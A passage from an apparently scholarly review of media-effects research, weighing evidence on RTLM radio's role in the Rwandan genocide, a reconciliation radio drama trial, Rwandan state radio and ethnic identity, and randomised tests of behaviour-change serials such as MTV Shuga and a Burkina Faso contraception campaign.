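The total differs slightly from the sum because of rounding. More than half of the total comes from ordinary civilians, for whom the estimated effect was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. The estimate for militias has stronger statistical support.

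The national share is modest partly because only about a fifth of Rwandans lived within range, so it understates the broadcasts' effect on the places that received them. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, RTLM would have caused about 50,000 deaths, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls this assumption speculative.

Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers, had asked foreign governments to jam the station. American officials estimated the cost at about $4 million and decided against it. If Yanagizawa-Drott's figures are right, jamming could have prevented a great deal of violence, but his calculation assumes that the organisers would not have found another way to spread their message.

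### Militias and neighbouring villages

Most of the effect on militia violence came from coverage in nearby villages. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of about 16,000 militia members to these spillovers and 6,000 to coverage in their own village. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of people within 10 kilometres who could hear RTLM was associated with 48 percent more militia violence. Coverage further away made no difference. The surrounding villages together had about 20 times as many people as the village itself, so each additional person within range in a nearby village had about a fifth of the effect of one in the village itself.

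Militia leaders who heard RTLM may have recruited men in villages without reception, much as opinion leaders pass on ideas in the two-step flow model. The militias may also have travelled to those villages themselves. The community courts tried people where the crime took place, so a man who heard the station at home and killed in the next village would be counted as a perpetrator in that village. One killer recalled reinforcements from the Interahamwe, the main militia, arriving by vehicle to lead the larger attacks. Either way, the broadcasts would have led to violence beyond their range, but only recruitment requires people in the villages without reception to have changed what they thought or did.

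Violence by ordinary civilians showed no such spillover. If news of the broadcasts had persuaded people wherever it spread, radio coverage in neighbouring areas should have raised civilian violence too.

### Schooling and the size of the Tutsi minority

RTLM's effect was weaker where more Hutu heads of household had been to primary school. Where that share was one standard deviation (6 percentage points) higher, the effect was about half as large. Results for literacy were similar. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that schooling protected people because those who could read had access to at least 30 independent newspapers, although Rwandan schools had also taught a version of history hostile to Tutsi, which might have made people more receptive to RTLM. But he had schooling figures only for whole communes, which also differed in ways that a control for household wealth may not capture.

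The effect was also weaker where Tutsi made up a larger share of the population, but only for violence by ordinary civilians, who may have thought it riskier to attack a larger group. Militias were armed and organised, so they had less reason to worry about the risk.

### What perpetrators told Straus

The political scientist Scott Straus had reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2007. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of that work, argues that RTLM was not the main reason the genocide spread or the main reason most people joined it.

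Killing took place across the whole country, far beyond RTLM's range. Straus did not know the exact range, so he tested four possibilities, including national coverage and coverage only around Kigali. None matched the dates on which killing began in different communes. One of the four relied on a technician's testimony to the tribunal that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the one in Kigali. That estimate of the range was probably wrong, because the official specifications that Yanagizawa-Drott used list the Muhe transmitter as ten times as powerful as Kigali's. Violence outside the range shows that RTLM was not necessary for genocide, but it does not show whether the station increased violence inside its range.

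Straus also found that most of the killing was over by early May, while the most extreme surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. This evidence is limited because he studied only 34 transcripts, of which just four came from the first month of the genocide and eleven had no date. Richards, Baele and Coan (2019), in *Studying "Radio Machete"*, later found 365 transcripts from RTLM and Radio Rwanda in Kinyarwanda, the national language, but could find no translation for 223 of them.

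Straus's best evidence comes from his 2002 interviews with 210 confessed and sentenced perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons. When he asked whether the radio had led them to take part, about 85 percent of the 176 who answered said no. None named it as the most important reason. Most said that a local official, a member of the local elite or a group of violent men had recruited them in person, at home, in bars, at markets or at public meetings. Prisoners might be expected to blame the radio to excuse themselves, so these denials are more believable. But people do not always know what influenced them, and a man may not have known that the neighbour who recruited him was acting on a broadcast.

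Perpetrators who said the radio had influenced them reported committing more violence and were more likely to have been leaders. It is unclear whether the radio made these men more violent or the most violent men were the keenest listeners. Straus concluded that RTLM had a "marginal but real" effect, mainly by encouraging hardliners and helping them dominate.

### A tenth of the perpetrators and a marginal effect

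Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate and Straus's interviews are fairly consistent with each other. If RTLM accounted for 10 percent of participation, 90 percent of the perpetrators would have taken part without it, and most of them could truthfully say that the radio had not led them to do so. The 15 percent who said it had could include men who would have joined anyway. Some of those who said it had not could have joined because of a militia leader who had listened to it.

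Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott also asked different questions. Straus asked whether radio was the main cause of the genocide and concluded that it was not, which is consistent with radio accounting for a tenth of participation. Yanagizawa-Drott asked how many fewer people would have taken part without radio, and his estimate of 51,000 is very large even if it is a small share of all participants.

Straus also argues that the broadcasts mattered only in the context of a civil war, a president's assassination and a state able to mobilise people in every village. *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a post on the political science blog Good Authority, pointed out that a local estimate of radio's effect cannot disprove this. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages only within Rwanda during the genocide, so his result shows little about what such broadcasts would do in a peaceful country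 whose government punished killers.

### Coverage is not listening

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could hear RTLM at home, not whether they listened. Danning, who worked for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech group, notes that people in rural Africa often carried radios to work or listened at a neighbour's house, and that many Rwandans farmed on slopes, where reception was better than in the valleys. One of Li's interviewees described a militia member who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell others what he had heard.

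These habits would make listening more similar across villages than coverage was, because people in villages with poor coverage would have heard the station too. That would usually hide an effect, so if Danning is right about the habits, the true effect of listening may be larger than Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate. To produce a false effect, the errors would have to be linked to something else that caused violence. Danning suggests that a government resettlement scheme, which moved people to hillsides or valley bottoms, could have made the errors systematic, but he does not show that it affected the results.

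Yanagizawa-Drott's placebo test does not answer the objection either, because it also measures coverage and does not show who listened. He repeated the analysis with Radio Rwanda's coverage and found no significant effect, while RTLM's effect remained. This makes it unlikely that good radio reception in itself went with more violence or more prosecutions.

Radio Rwanda is also an imperfect placebo. Richards and her co-authors write that the two stations shared staff and equipment and that both broadcast similarly extremist material once the genocide began. If so, Radio Rwanda should have had some effect too. Li found, however, that power struggles had largely paralysed Radio Rwanda in the opening weeks, when much of the killing took place. One listener recalled that on the morning after the president's death it played classical music while RTLM gave the news. The stations may therefore have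 differed most in the opening weeks, though differences in popularity and trust could explain the result as well as differences in content.

Yanagizawa-Drott estimated a spillover coefficient of 2.04 for radio coverage in neighboring villages, with a 95 percent interval starting at 0.53. Measurement error could create a false spillover, because if a village's own coverage is a poor measure of what its people heard, coverage next door could act as a second measure. He calculated that errors of the size engineers find when they test signal predictions would produce a false coefficient of 0.16. But those tests cover only signals, and listening may be much more loosely tied to coverage.

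He also considered errors that made up three-fifths of the variation in measured coverage, and reported that they would produce a false spillover coefficient of 0.42. This seems to overlook that, with errors so large, the true effect of a village's own coverage must also be larger. With that correction, his formulas give about 0.8, which is within the interval. Poor measurement could therefore explain part of the spillover, but probably not most of it. It should also create a false spillover for ordinary civilians, and Yanagizawa-Drott found none.

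Danning then tested whether RTLM coverage helps to predict violence in villages that were not used to estimate the model. Given two villages, Yanagizawa-Drott's model correctly picked the one with more prosecutions 64.4 percent of the time. With RTLM coverage removed from the model, it did so 64.5 percent of the time. This is limited evidence against an effect, because villages differed in many other ways, and a factor that typically changed prosecutions by about 12 percent could be a real cause and still add almost nothing to the predictions.

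### A newer analysis

Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) pose the most serious challenge to the figure of 51,000 in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*. Using new data on RTLM's coverage and what they consider more accurate measures of participation, they found no significant link between coverage and participation. A modest effect is still possible, but Yanagizawa-Drott's 10 percent now looks like one disputed estimate rather than an established figure.

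Danning cites an earlier study by Hollie Nyseth Brehm that also found no link when it compared whole communes. This is weaker evidence against Yanagizawa-Drott's finding, because his design depends on differences between villages in the same commune, and averaging over the commune removes them.

Nyseth Nzitatira and her co-authors found that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with RTLM coverage. This conflicts with Straus's conclusion about timing, which relied on guesses about the station's range. The researchers suggest that the broadcasts helped to create a group large enough to start the killing. RTLM may therefore have influenced when violence began more than how many people eventually took part.

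### Persuasion, permission and coordination

None of these studies directly measured how the broadcasts worked. The simplest possibility is that they persuaded listeners. RTLM's presenters told Hutu that Tutsi civilians were working with the rebels and wanted to bring back the old monarchy. Straus found that perpetrators who listened to RTLM held more hostile views of Tutsi, but they may have chosen the station because they already held those views.

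The presenters also announced that killing would go unpunished. They made clear that the government would not protect Tutsi and that people who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. This threat was credible because militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide. Listeners learned what the people in power would allow and what they demanded. A man who wanted his neighbour's cattle, or who feared for his own life, could act on that knowledge without hating Tutsi any more than before.

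A broadcast can also help people coordinate. Joining an attack is safer when many others join, so each local leader needs to know what the others will do. A public broadcast can create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In an early draft of his paper, Yanagizawa (2009) modelled RTLM as a public signal about the value of violence. Militia violence rose sharply only once a large part of a village could hear the station, as one would expect if men needed to know that others were listening. But the margins of error are wide, and the same pattern could arise if listeners reinforced one another's beliefs.

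Overall, the evidence fits permission and coordination better than mass persuasion. The estimated effect was proportionally largest among militias, most civilians said they had been recruited in person, and many of Straus's interviewees thought the broadcasts were meant for the authorities. Persuasion may still have mattered for the thousands of civilians whose participation Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to RTLM, since coverage in neighbouring villages did not affect them.

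RTLM may also have changed what people thought their neighbours approved of. Li reports that a presenter asked men at a roadblock to name the station's presenters, and said that anyone who couldn't must not like the station. A mason told Li that some people opposed RTLM but did not dare say so publicly. One Tutsi man bought a recording by a singer whose anti-Tutsi songs RTLM often played, to show his loyalty to the regime. If enough people hid their disapproval, others would have overestimated support for the killing, as the students in Schroeder and Prentice's study overestimated support for heavy drinking. Nobody surveyed Rwandans in 1994 about what they believed and what they thought their neighbours believed. Paluck did try to measure the two separately when she tested a reconciliation drama in Rwanda after the genocide.

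## Reconciliation radio in Rwanda after the genocide

Ten years after RTLM's presenters urged Hutu to kill Tutsi, a Dutch non-governmental organisation began broadcasting a radio drama intended to make such violence less likely. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested it for a year and concluded that it changed listeners' social norms and some of their behaviour but hardly changed their personal beliefs. A later study of Rwanda's state radio suggests broadcasts can also change how people treat other ethnic groups in private.

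### A drama about two villages

The organisation La Benevolencija launched *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") in 2004, one of many dramas written to change behaviour as well as to entertain. Rwanda's government restricts public talk of ethnicity, so the scriptwriters told the story of Hutu and Tutsi through two invented villages on opposite hills. In the story, land runs short, the government favours one village, and people from the poorer village attack the richer one. A young man and woman from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace, defying the leaders who want violence. According to La Benevolencija's page *New dawn*, the drama has run for more than 20 years, and the two villages now face an influx of refugees.

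Some characters explained ideas directly. A wise man told community leaders where violence comes from, and a healer explained to a traumatised woman what her symptoms meant. Other characters set an example by making friends across the divide or speaking out against a leader. Paluck expected the explanations to affect listeners' beliefs and the examples to affect their norms.

### The year of listening

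Paluck chose twelve communities. Eight were ordinary communities from four regions, two were communities of genocide survivors, and two were communities of Twa, a minority of about 1 percent of Rwandans. She paired each community with the most similar one of its kind, then chose at random which of the two would hear *Musekeweya*. The other heard *Urunana* ("Hand in Hand"), a drama about reproductive health and HIV. In each community she picked 40 adults at random from official lists, 480 people in all. More than two-thirds of them said the violence of 1994 had killed at least one of their relatives.

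Once a month, research assistants brought a portable stereo, played four 20-minute episodes and shared drinks with the group. Listeners talked a lot during and after the episodes, and the assistants never started or steered the discussion. *Musekeweya* was also on national radio, so Paluck asked the health groups not to listen to it for a year and promised them tapes of the whole series at the end. Halfway through the year, the health groups seemed not to know the drama's main characters. If some of them did listen, the trial would have understated the drama's effect.

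The two dramas had similar numbers of love stories and jokes. The main difference was that characters openly disagreed with leaders or peers in 56 percent of *Musekeweya* episodes and in no *Urunana* episodes.

### What changed and what did not

At the end of the year, interviewers read statements aloud and each person pointed to one of four circles, from a small one for strong disagreement to a large one for strong agreement. For most of Paluck's estimates, the table shows how many percentage points the drama would change a person's chance of giving the answer it encouraged, if that chance were otherwise 50 percent.

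| Answer the drama encouraged | Paluck's category | Shift | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | Belief | +2 | No |
| Mass violence does not come suddenly | Belief | 0 | No |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Belief | −5 | No |
| Traumatised people are not "crazy" | Belief | 0 | No |
| Perpetrators can be traumatised too | Belief | +3 | No |
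| People can recover from trauma | Belief | −6 | Borderline |
| I do not tell my children to marry within their group | Norm | +11 | Yes |
| We should speak up when we disagree | Norm | +11 | Yes |
| I should talk about painful experiences | Norm | +9 | Yes |
| It is not naive to trust | Norm | +6 | Yes |
| There is no mistrust in my community | Norm | +4 | No |

Someone with a 50 percent chance of advising their children to marry within their own group would have had roughly a 40 percent chance after a year of listening to *Musekeweya*. Yet the listeners were no more likely than the health groups to believe that mixed marriages bring peace or that bystanders share responsibility for violence. The drama taught that ordinary people become violent, but in group discussions 17 percent of the listeners' comments on the causes of violence blamed "evil people", compared with 5 percent in the health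 groups.

Listeners to *Musekeweya* reported slightly more empathy than the health groups. They averaged 3.52 on a four-point scale of how often they tried to imagine the thoughts and feelings of prisoners, survivors, poor people and leaders, compared with 3.41 in the health groups.

At the farewell party, the team gave each community one stereo and a set of tapes, and suggested that people decide together how to share them and pay for batteries. Two researchers quietly wrote down what people said. In the health groups, someone usually proposed giving everything to the local official, and the others agreed. In the *Musekeweya* groups, people often objected that the group could look after the stereo itself or elect someone to do it. Across the six pairs, the *Musekeweya* groups raised seven dissenting opinions and the health groups one. The ratio was also seven to one for comments about the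 group's ability to cooperate.

### Dissent in public

In *Deference, Dissent, and Dispute Resolution* (2009), Paluck and Green reported further results from the trial and added two prisons, for a total of 14 sites and 556 people. They studied obedience because many accounts of the genocide blame a habit of following orders. For someone with a 30 percent chance of strongly agreeing that they should voice disagreement, listening to *Musekeweya* would have raised that chance to about 40 percent.

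Paluck and Green also compared what people said in private and in front of their neighbours. In private interviews, 80 percent agreed that there was mistrust in their community, with no difference between the health and *Musekeweya* listeners. In group discussions, leaving out the survivors, more than 60 percent of the health groups' comments about mistrust denied it, against fewer than 20 percent of the *Musekeweya* groups' comments. Admitting to mistrust takes some courage in Rwanda, where the official line is unity and reconciliation. However, the group percentages rest on very few comments. Counting site by site, Paluck and Green found nine denials in the health groups and one in the *Musekeweya* groups, and five of the nine came from a single community in the north-west.

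The government watches the north-west closely because it was the base of Hutu extremism before 1994. In the pair of communities there, neither voiced dissent about the stereo, and the two gave nearly the same answers on whether to speak up. But the *Musekeweya* listeners were more willing to admit mistrust and talked more about cooperating than the other community. The drama may have had less effect where dissent was more dangerous, although two communities are too few to be sure.

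In another exercise, groups heard an unfinished scene about hungry refugees arriving at a village border and acted out an ending. All of them welcomed the refugees. Paluck and Green write that the *Musekeweya* groups never asked the government or aid agencies for help, while 16 of the 21 comments the health groups made about how to provide for the refugees did. *Using Media to Change Norms and Behaviors in Post-Genocide Rwanda*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, repeats this claim. But in Paluck and Green's own site-by-site figures, the *Musekeweya* groups relied on government aid in eight cases and the health groups in six. This result is best set aside until someone explains the discrepancy.

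The drama did not make people more willing to mix with other groups. Interviewers asked whether people would greet, work with, share a beer or food with, or let their child marry into the family of someone from another group who had harmed their own. Average answers were almost identical among listeners and the comparison group. This gives some reassurance that listeners were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since people trying to please them would probably have claimed to be more tolerant.

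### Twelve communities

Paluck interviewed 480 people but randomised only twelve communities. People in the same village share a mayor, a history and a year of conversation, so their answers are not independent. She used a standard adjustment for this, but such adjustments tend to overstate certainty when there are few groups.

A simpler check counts only which community came out ahead in each pair. If the drama had no effect, the community that heard it would be equally likely to come out ahead or behind. In the stereo discussions, four of the six pairs differed in the number of dissenting opinions, and the *Musekeweya* community had more in all four. The chance of all four favoring the same side, whichever side it was, would be 1 in 8. Paluck reported a probability below 1 in 20, probably because her test used an approximation that works poorly with so few pairs. The same is true of the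 comments about cooperation.

The evidence is stronger when the two kinds of comment are added together. The *Musekeweya* community then leads in all six pairs, and a result this consistent, in either direction, would occur by chance 1 time in 32. In all seven pairs, including the prisons, the *Musekeweya* listeners also agreed less that they should keep quiet, which has a 1 in 64 probability by the same measure. The effect on dissent is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the gaps were large in the Twa communities and prisons and small in several others.

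### Were these really norms?

Most of Paluck's norm items did not ask what other people approve of. "I advise my children" concerns a person's own conduct, and "I should never talk" about painful experiences concerns their own duty. The item on dissent is ambiguous because Paluck's article gives it as "we should keep quiet", while the questionnaire she and Green published has "I should keep quiet". Answers to the item that asked most directly what other people were like, on mistrust in the community, did not change.

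The survey therefore shows that listeners changed their standards for their own behaviour. The group discussions are better evidence that they also changed their views of what their neighbours approved of. In the *Musekeweya* groups, 27 percent of comments about mixed marriage described it as setting an example or changing attitudes in the family and community, compared with 6 percent in the health groups. Only the health groups described it as a private choice. *Musekeweya* listeners were also more willing to disagree in front of others, as one would expect if they thought the group would accept disagreement.

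A different problem with the belief items is that several had little room to rise. In the health groups, the average answer on whether mixed marriage contributes to peace was 3.65 out of 4, and both sets of listeners already agreed strongly that violence grows out of small acts. This does not explain the answers on whether mass violence comes suddenly, which averaged about 2.8 in both sets. A year of contrary messages made no difference to them. Paluck suggests that people resist messages on subjects they know from bitter experience. One participant recalled that the violence "fell upon us like a sudden rain".

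### The programme and the company

Everyone in the trial listened in a group, because most Rwandans without their own radio listen with family or neighbours. The trial therefore cannot show how *Musekeweya* would have affected someone listening alone. A person in a group hears the hero defy a leader and also sees the neighbours cheer. Paluck says the programme's effect is "inseparable" from that of hearing it together. Arias (2018), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, later tried to separate the two effects in Mexico by comparing private and public broadcasts of the same programme.

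Paluck also could not tell whether listeners spoke up because they thought others would approve, or decided that speaking up was acceptable after noticing their neighbours do it.

### State radio and ethnic identity

*Musekeweya* was only a small part of what Rwandans heard. Since the genocide, the government has tried to replace Hutu and Tutsi identities with a Rwandan one through schoolbooks, compulsory community work and Radio Rwanda, the state station that also carried the drama. In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) used the terrain design to estimate the station's effect. In 2013 and 2014 they studied 438 farmers from 52 villages, about half of whom had good reception. In a follow-up survey, people in villages with a signal were about 40 percentage points more likely to listen to the station regularly.

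Blouin and Mukand could not ask people in Rwanda about their ethnicity, so they instead asked which government payments people were eligible for. One of these is a fund for genocide survivors that in practice only Tutsi can receive.

Blouin and Mukand had to allow for the possibility that people would hide their real views. Under a law against "genocide ideology", the authorities can jail people they suspect of ethnic prejudice, and the ruling party has informants in the villages. Critics argue that Rwandans only pretend to be reconciled. If the radio had simply taught people what to say, a survey about trust would show an improvement that did not exist. The researchers therefore relied mainly on tasks in which a prudent or polite answer was less obvious.

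One of these looked like a memory test. An interviewer showed each person photographs of eight men, four Hutu and four Tutsi, and read out a bland remark about each, such as that he liked long walks. A few minutes later the person had to match the remarks to the photographs, and earned money for each correct match. People who mentally sort the men by ethnicity tend to confuse one Tutsi with another Tutsi. For any remark, three of the seven wrong photographs showed a man of the same ethnicity, so 43 percent of random mistakes would fall within the ethnic group. The actual share was 86 percent in villages without Radio Rwanda's signal and 10 to 13 percentage points lower in villages with it.

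This is the study's best evidence that fear and politeness don't explain the results, because people had no reason to suspect that the test was about ethnicity and would have lost money by answering carelessly. But more than 70 percent of mistakes in villages with the signal were within the same ethnic group, so people there had not stopped noticing ethnicity. Noticing it less is not the same as being less prejudiced, although people who noticed it less did trust the other group more in a later game.

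In a second task, people chose five partners for a joint activity from a room of strangers, knowing that the researchers would actually pair some participants with one of their choices. In places without the radio signal, about 42 percent of the chosen partners were from the other ethnic group, and the share was about 16 percentage points higher in places with it.

### Private and public trust

The most direct test of insincerity was a trust game. One player received 600 francs, about a day's wage, and decided how much to send to a stranger. The interviewer doubled the amount, and the stranger chose how much to send back. Sending more was a sign of trust. A dice roll decided whether the choice stayed confidential or was shown on a poster to others at the session.

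When the choice was confidential, people in villages with the radio signal sent partners from the other ethnic group about 150 francs more than people elsewhere, who sent an average of 325. They sent no more to partners from their own group. When the choice was public, the radio made no clear difference, apparently because people without the signal already sent more when others could see. Blouin and Mukand infer that people without the signal were hiding some of their distrust, and that people with it had less distrust to hide.

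The argument is clever but rests on small samples. Only 92 people played the confidential version with someone from the other group, and 71 played the public one. Blouin and Mukand adjusted for more than 30 characteristics of the players, villages and interviewers, which is many for samples this small. Without any adjustment, people in the radio villages sent less. That alone is no reason to reject the result, since the terrain design depends on holding location constant, but it means the finding depends heavily on the adjustments. In villages without the signal, the difference between public and confidential offers was significant in some of their analyses but not all.

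The confidential game was not fully private either. The two players met face to face, and the researchers had chosen them from lists supplied by village officials. People who had heard more government broadcasts might have been warier of being reported. Blouin and Mukand acknowledge this possibility and point out that the photograph test avoids it.

### Behaviour and private belief

Both studies found that radio changed how people behaved towards one another, but they differ on whether it also changed private attitudes. In Paluck's trial, people spoke up more and gave their children different advice, but their beliefs and their willingness to mix with other groups stayed the same. Blouin and Mukand did not ask about such beliefs, but they argue that private attitudes changed too.

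Length of exposure may explain the difference. Paluck's listeners heard 80 minutes of drama a month for a year, while the farmers had lived for about a decade with a station that spoke for the government, and the private stations mostly avoided politics. Paluck raised the possibility that norms might change first and beliefs later, as people come to agree with what they have grown used to doing. But the two studies used different people and different measures, so comparing them cannot show that this happened.

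Ervin Staub and Laurie Pearlman, psychologists who had advised on the drama, published a commentary on the trial. Paluck's reply, *What's in a norm?* (2009), presents the dispute as being over whether people change by learning or through the influence of their group. The trial's results on dissent favour group influence. On mixed marriage, the trial also resembles the Saudi experiment, in which most men already approved of women working and needed only to learn that others did too. Most Rwandans in the trial already believed that mixed marriages help to keep the peace, so the drama did not have to persuade them. It would be risky to assume that a broadcast could change a norm as easily where most people privately support it.

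A longer trial could have shown whether beliefs eventually changed. But Paluck gave the health groups the tapes of *Musekeweya*, as she had promised. A year later the two sets of communities gave similar answers, which could mean that the health groups had caught up or that the drama's effects had faded.

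## Serial dramas written to change behaviour

Many radio and television serials that, like *Musekeweya*, were written to change behaviour draw on a method that Miguel Sabido, a producer at the Mexican network Televisa, developed in the 1970s. For decades, most of the evidence came from people who had made the serials or helped set them up, and they reported large effects. More recent randomised trials have found smaller effects, and in several of them people changed their behaviour but not their values.

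### Good, bad and undecided characters

Between 1967 and 1970 Sabido made four telenovelas about Mexican history for Televisa. Singhal and Rogers (1989) date the idea of a telenovela to promote social development to 1974. One inspiration was *Simplemente María*, a 1969 Peruvian telenovela about a maid who prospers by learning to sew. Sewing machine sales rose where it aired, though its makers had not meant it as a lesson. Sabido wanted to produce such effects on purpose.

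He turned to the psychologist Albert Bandura, who had shown that children often copied an adult they had seen attack an inflatable doll, in person or on film. Bandura argued that people learn new behaviour by watching what others do and what happens to them as a result. A Sabido serial therefore has good characters, who live by the value the writers want to promote, and bad characters, who reject it. The Communication Initiative's *Sabido Methodology* adds a third type, the transitional character, who starts out undecided or on the wrong path. The audience sees all of them rewarded or punished for what they do.

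The Tanzanian radio serial *Twende na Wakati* ("Let's Go with the Times") followed this pattern. Mkwaju, a truck driver, drinks, neglects his family, sleeps with women along his route and eventually develops AIDS. His wife Tunu is the transitional character. She puts up with him at first, but gradually gains confidence, starts a small business and leaves him. A listener in Tunu's position hears a woman with the same problem work out what to do, and Bandura thought people drew the most inspiration from characters like her.

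According to Compass for SBC's *Theoretical Framework Sabido Methodology*, writers using the Sabido method begin by researching the audience's culture, then draw up a grid of the values that the good and bad characters will represent. *The theory heard around the world* describes how producers hire local scriptwriters and follow the audience's reactions while a serial is on air so they can adjust the plot.

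### From Mexico to Population Media Center

Sabido made seven of these telenovelas. *Ven Conmigo* ("Come with Me"), broadcast from 1975, promoted adult literacy classes, and about 840,000 people enrolled in the year it was on air, roughly nine times as many as the year before. *Acompáñame* ("Accompany Me"), in 1977 and 1978, presented family planning as a way to make family life more harmonious. While it was on air, enrolment at family planning clinics rose by 33 percent after falling slightly the year before, and contraceptive sales rose by 23 percent, compared with 7 percent the previous year.

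Advocates of the method still cite these figures, which have no comparison group. The Mexican government had reversed its population policy in 1974 and was running its own campaigns, with slogans such as "the small family lives better". Romo's *Señora usted decide* discusses *Acompáñame* together with these campaigns. Everyone in Mexico could be exposed to both at once, so the rise in enrolment does not show how much either contributed.

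The American organisation Population Communications International helped broadcasters in India, Kenya and Tanzania adopt the method. In 1998 William Ryerson, who had worked there, founded Population Media Center, which became the main producer of Sabido-style serials. The Durango Herald reported that it worked in 18 countries.

### Twende na Wakati and Hum Log

The Tanzanian evaluation was better designed than the Mexican ones. Radio Tanzania began broadcasting *Twende na Wakati* in 1993, but the station in the Dodoma region did not carry it until 1995. Everett Rogers, Peter Vaughan and colleagues (1999) surveyed about 2,750 households every year for five years. Contraceptive use rose in the areas with the serial but stayed flat in Dodoma until the serial began there, and then it rose there too.

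The second rise makes it harder to attribute the result to a long-standing difference between Dodoma and the rest of the country. But Dodoma was the only comparison region, so a new clinic programme or a bad harvest there could have produced the same pattern, and interviewing more households would not rule that out. The researchers also questioned new clients at 79 clinics, and 41 percent named the serial as an influence, though some of those women would presumably have gone to a clinic anyway.

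India's state broadcaster showed *Hum Log* ("We People") in 1984 and 1985. Its writers had Sabido's method in mind and wanted to raise the status of women. They meant Bhagwanti, a submissive wife and mother who endures her husband's drinking, as a warning against submission. When Rogers and Arvind Singhal surveyed viewers, they found that many, including many women, admired her. Viewers could take her suffering as proof of her devotion.

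This is a weakness in a method that relies on identification, in which viewers take on a character's aims and point of view. Writers can't decide whom the audience will side with. This weakness may help explain why *Hum Log* did not make viewers more aware of women's issues. Iversen and Palmer-Jones point out that Indian research from the 1980s is at odds with the large effects Jensen and Oster reported for cable television, though they allow that rural viewers may have become more responsive by 2001.

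### MTV Shuga in Nigeria

*MTV Shuga* is a television drama about sex and HIV among young Africans. Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera (2019), in *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, tested its third season, set in Nigeria, before it was widely available there. They invited about 5,000 people aged 18 to 25, in 80 urban and suburban locations, to two screenings totalling about three hours. They showed *Shuga* in 54 locations chosen at random. In the other 26 they showed *Gidi Up*, a Nigerian series with a similar setting but no health message.

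At least eight months later, the researchers gave people vouchers for a free HIV test. About 3 percent of the comparison group used them, and the share was 3.1 percentage points higher among people invited to *Shuga*. Knowledge about HIV improved by 0.13 standard deviations and attitudes towards people with HIV by 0.10, and fewer people reported having several sexual partners at the same time. Chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, was 55 percent less common among invited women, but this estimate rests on few cases because the infection was rare.

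Condom use did not change, although the series repeatedly promoted it. When the researchers offered participants a choice between money and packs of condoms, *Shuga* viewers chose condoms no more often than the others did. This also suggests that viewers weren't simply trying to please the researchers. Four in five participants could get a condom within ten minutes.

Banerjee and his colleagues also tested whether *Shuga* worked by changing social norms. In half of the *Shuga* locations, they added clips and statistics showing that other young viewers agreed with its messages. They also let half of the participants bring up to two friends. Neither step made a detectable difference on average, though only 47 percent of those who could bring a friend did so. Viewers' beliefs about their community's attitudes to HIV shifted a little, but this did not explain the change in their own attitudes.

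In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, telling men what their neighbours thought about women working outside the home did change behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that norms may matter less for private decisions such as taking an HIV test. Neighbours can see whether a man's wife goes out to work.

Identification seems to have mattered more. The researchers asked viewers how far they shared the characters' feelings and aims and how absorbed they were in the story. *Shuga*'s effects on knowledge and some other outcomes were larger among viewers who scored higher on these measures. However, the researchers did not assign absorption at random, and people who already cared about HIV might both enjoy the series more and learn more from it. The pattern remained when the researchers compared viewers by wealth, language and other recorded traits.

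### Radio and contraception in Burkina Faso

In *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026) randomised both who had a radio and what was on it, which made their trial unusually informative. They chose 8 of 16 local stations at random to carry a family planning campaign for two and a half years. In areas with and without the campaign, they then gave radios to a random half of the households that had none. They surveyed about 7,500 women at the start and at the end.

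Instead of a serial, stations in the campaign broadcast ten 90-second spots a day, many with a short story in which a character reaches a decision, and three hour-long phone-in programmes a week. Development Media International, which made them, first investigated what women did not know about contraception and what worried them. Its programmes replaced some of the stations' usual debates and phone-ins.

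| Comparison | Change in the share of women using modern contraception |
|---|---|
| Getting a radio where there was no campaign | −4.6 points |
| Getting a radio where there was a campaign | +5.3 points |
| Living in a campaign area, with or without a radio | +5.1 points |

In areas without the campaign, 29.5 percent of women used modern contraception. The campaign persuaded about 7 percent of the women who would not otherwise have used it, assuming it reached every woman in the area. Clinic records, which do not depend on what women tell interviewers, also show more contraceptives distributed in campaign areas, although some of those estimates are imprecise.

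The campaign improved women's knowledge of contraception. In campaign areas, the share who believed that modern contraception causes sterility fell from 26 to 17 percent. The number of children women wanted did not fall, and their views on the roles of men and women did not change. The campaign was most effective among women who were already using contraception, many of them irregularly, and it also worked among women who wanted to avoid pregnancy but were not using any.

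The fall in contraceptive use among women who got a radio without the campaign contrasts with the results from Brazil and India, where television seemed to spread the habits of richer, urban people. The local stations gave a lot of time to phone-ins where callers condemned family planning, and the presenters felt unable to contradict them. Glennerster and her colleagues think these programmes made women more aware of the local norm and pressured them to follow it. The fall was largest, 8.7 points, among women who wanted to avoid pregnancy but were not using contraception when the study began.

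This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly, and the result is barely statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 9 points to almost no change. If it holds up, a broadcaster with no agenda can strengthen a conservative norm by letting its audience hear one another.

### Films about violence in Uganda

*Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure* (Green, Wilke and Cooper, 2020) describes villagers who were reluctant to report a man who beat his wife because they expected others to call them gossips. The researchers organised free film festivals in 112 villages, showing one Hollywood film a week for six weeks. In 48 villages chosen at random, the intervals included three short films about domestic violence, each 4.5 to 8 minutes long. Local screenwriters wrote them in Luganda, the local language.

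In the first two films a neighbour hears a woman's screams and says nothing, and the woman dies. In the third, a beaten wife tells her parents, who believe her and alert the village women's representative, and the couple's relationship improves. The researchers based this contrast on Bandura's theory.

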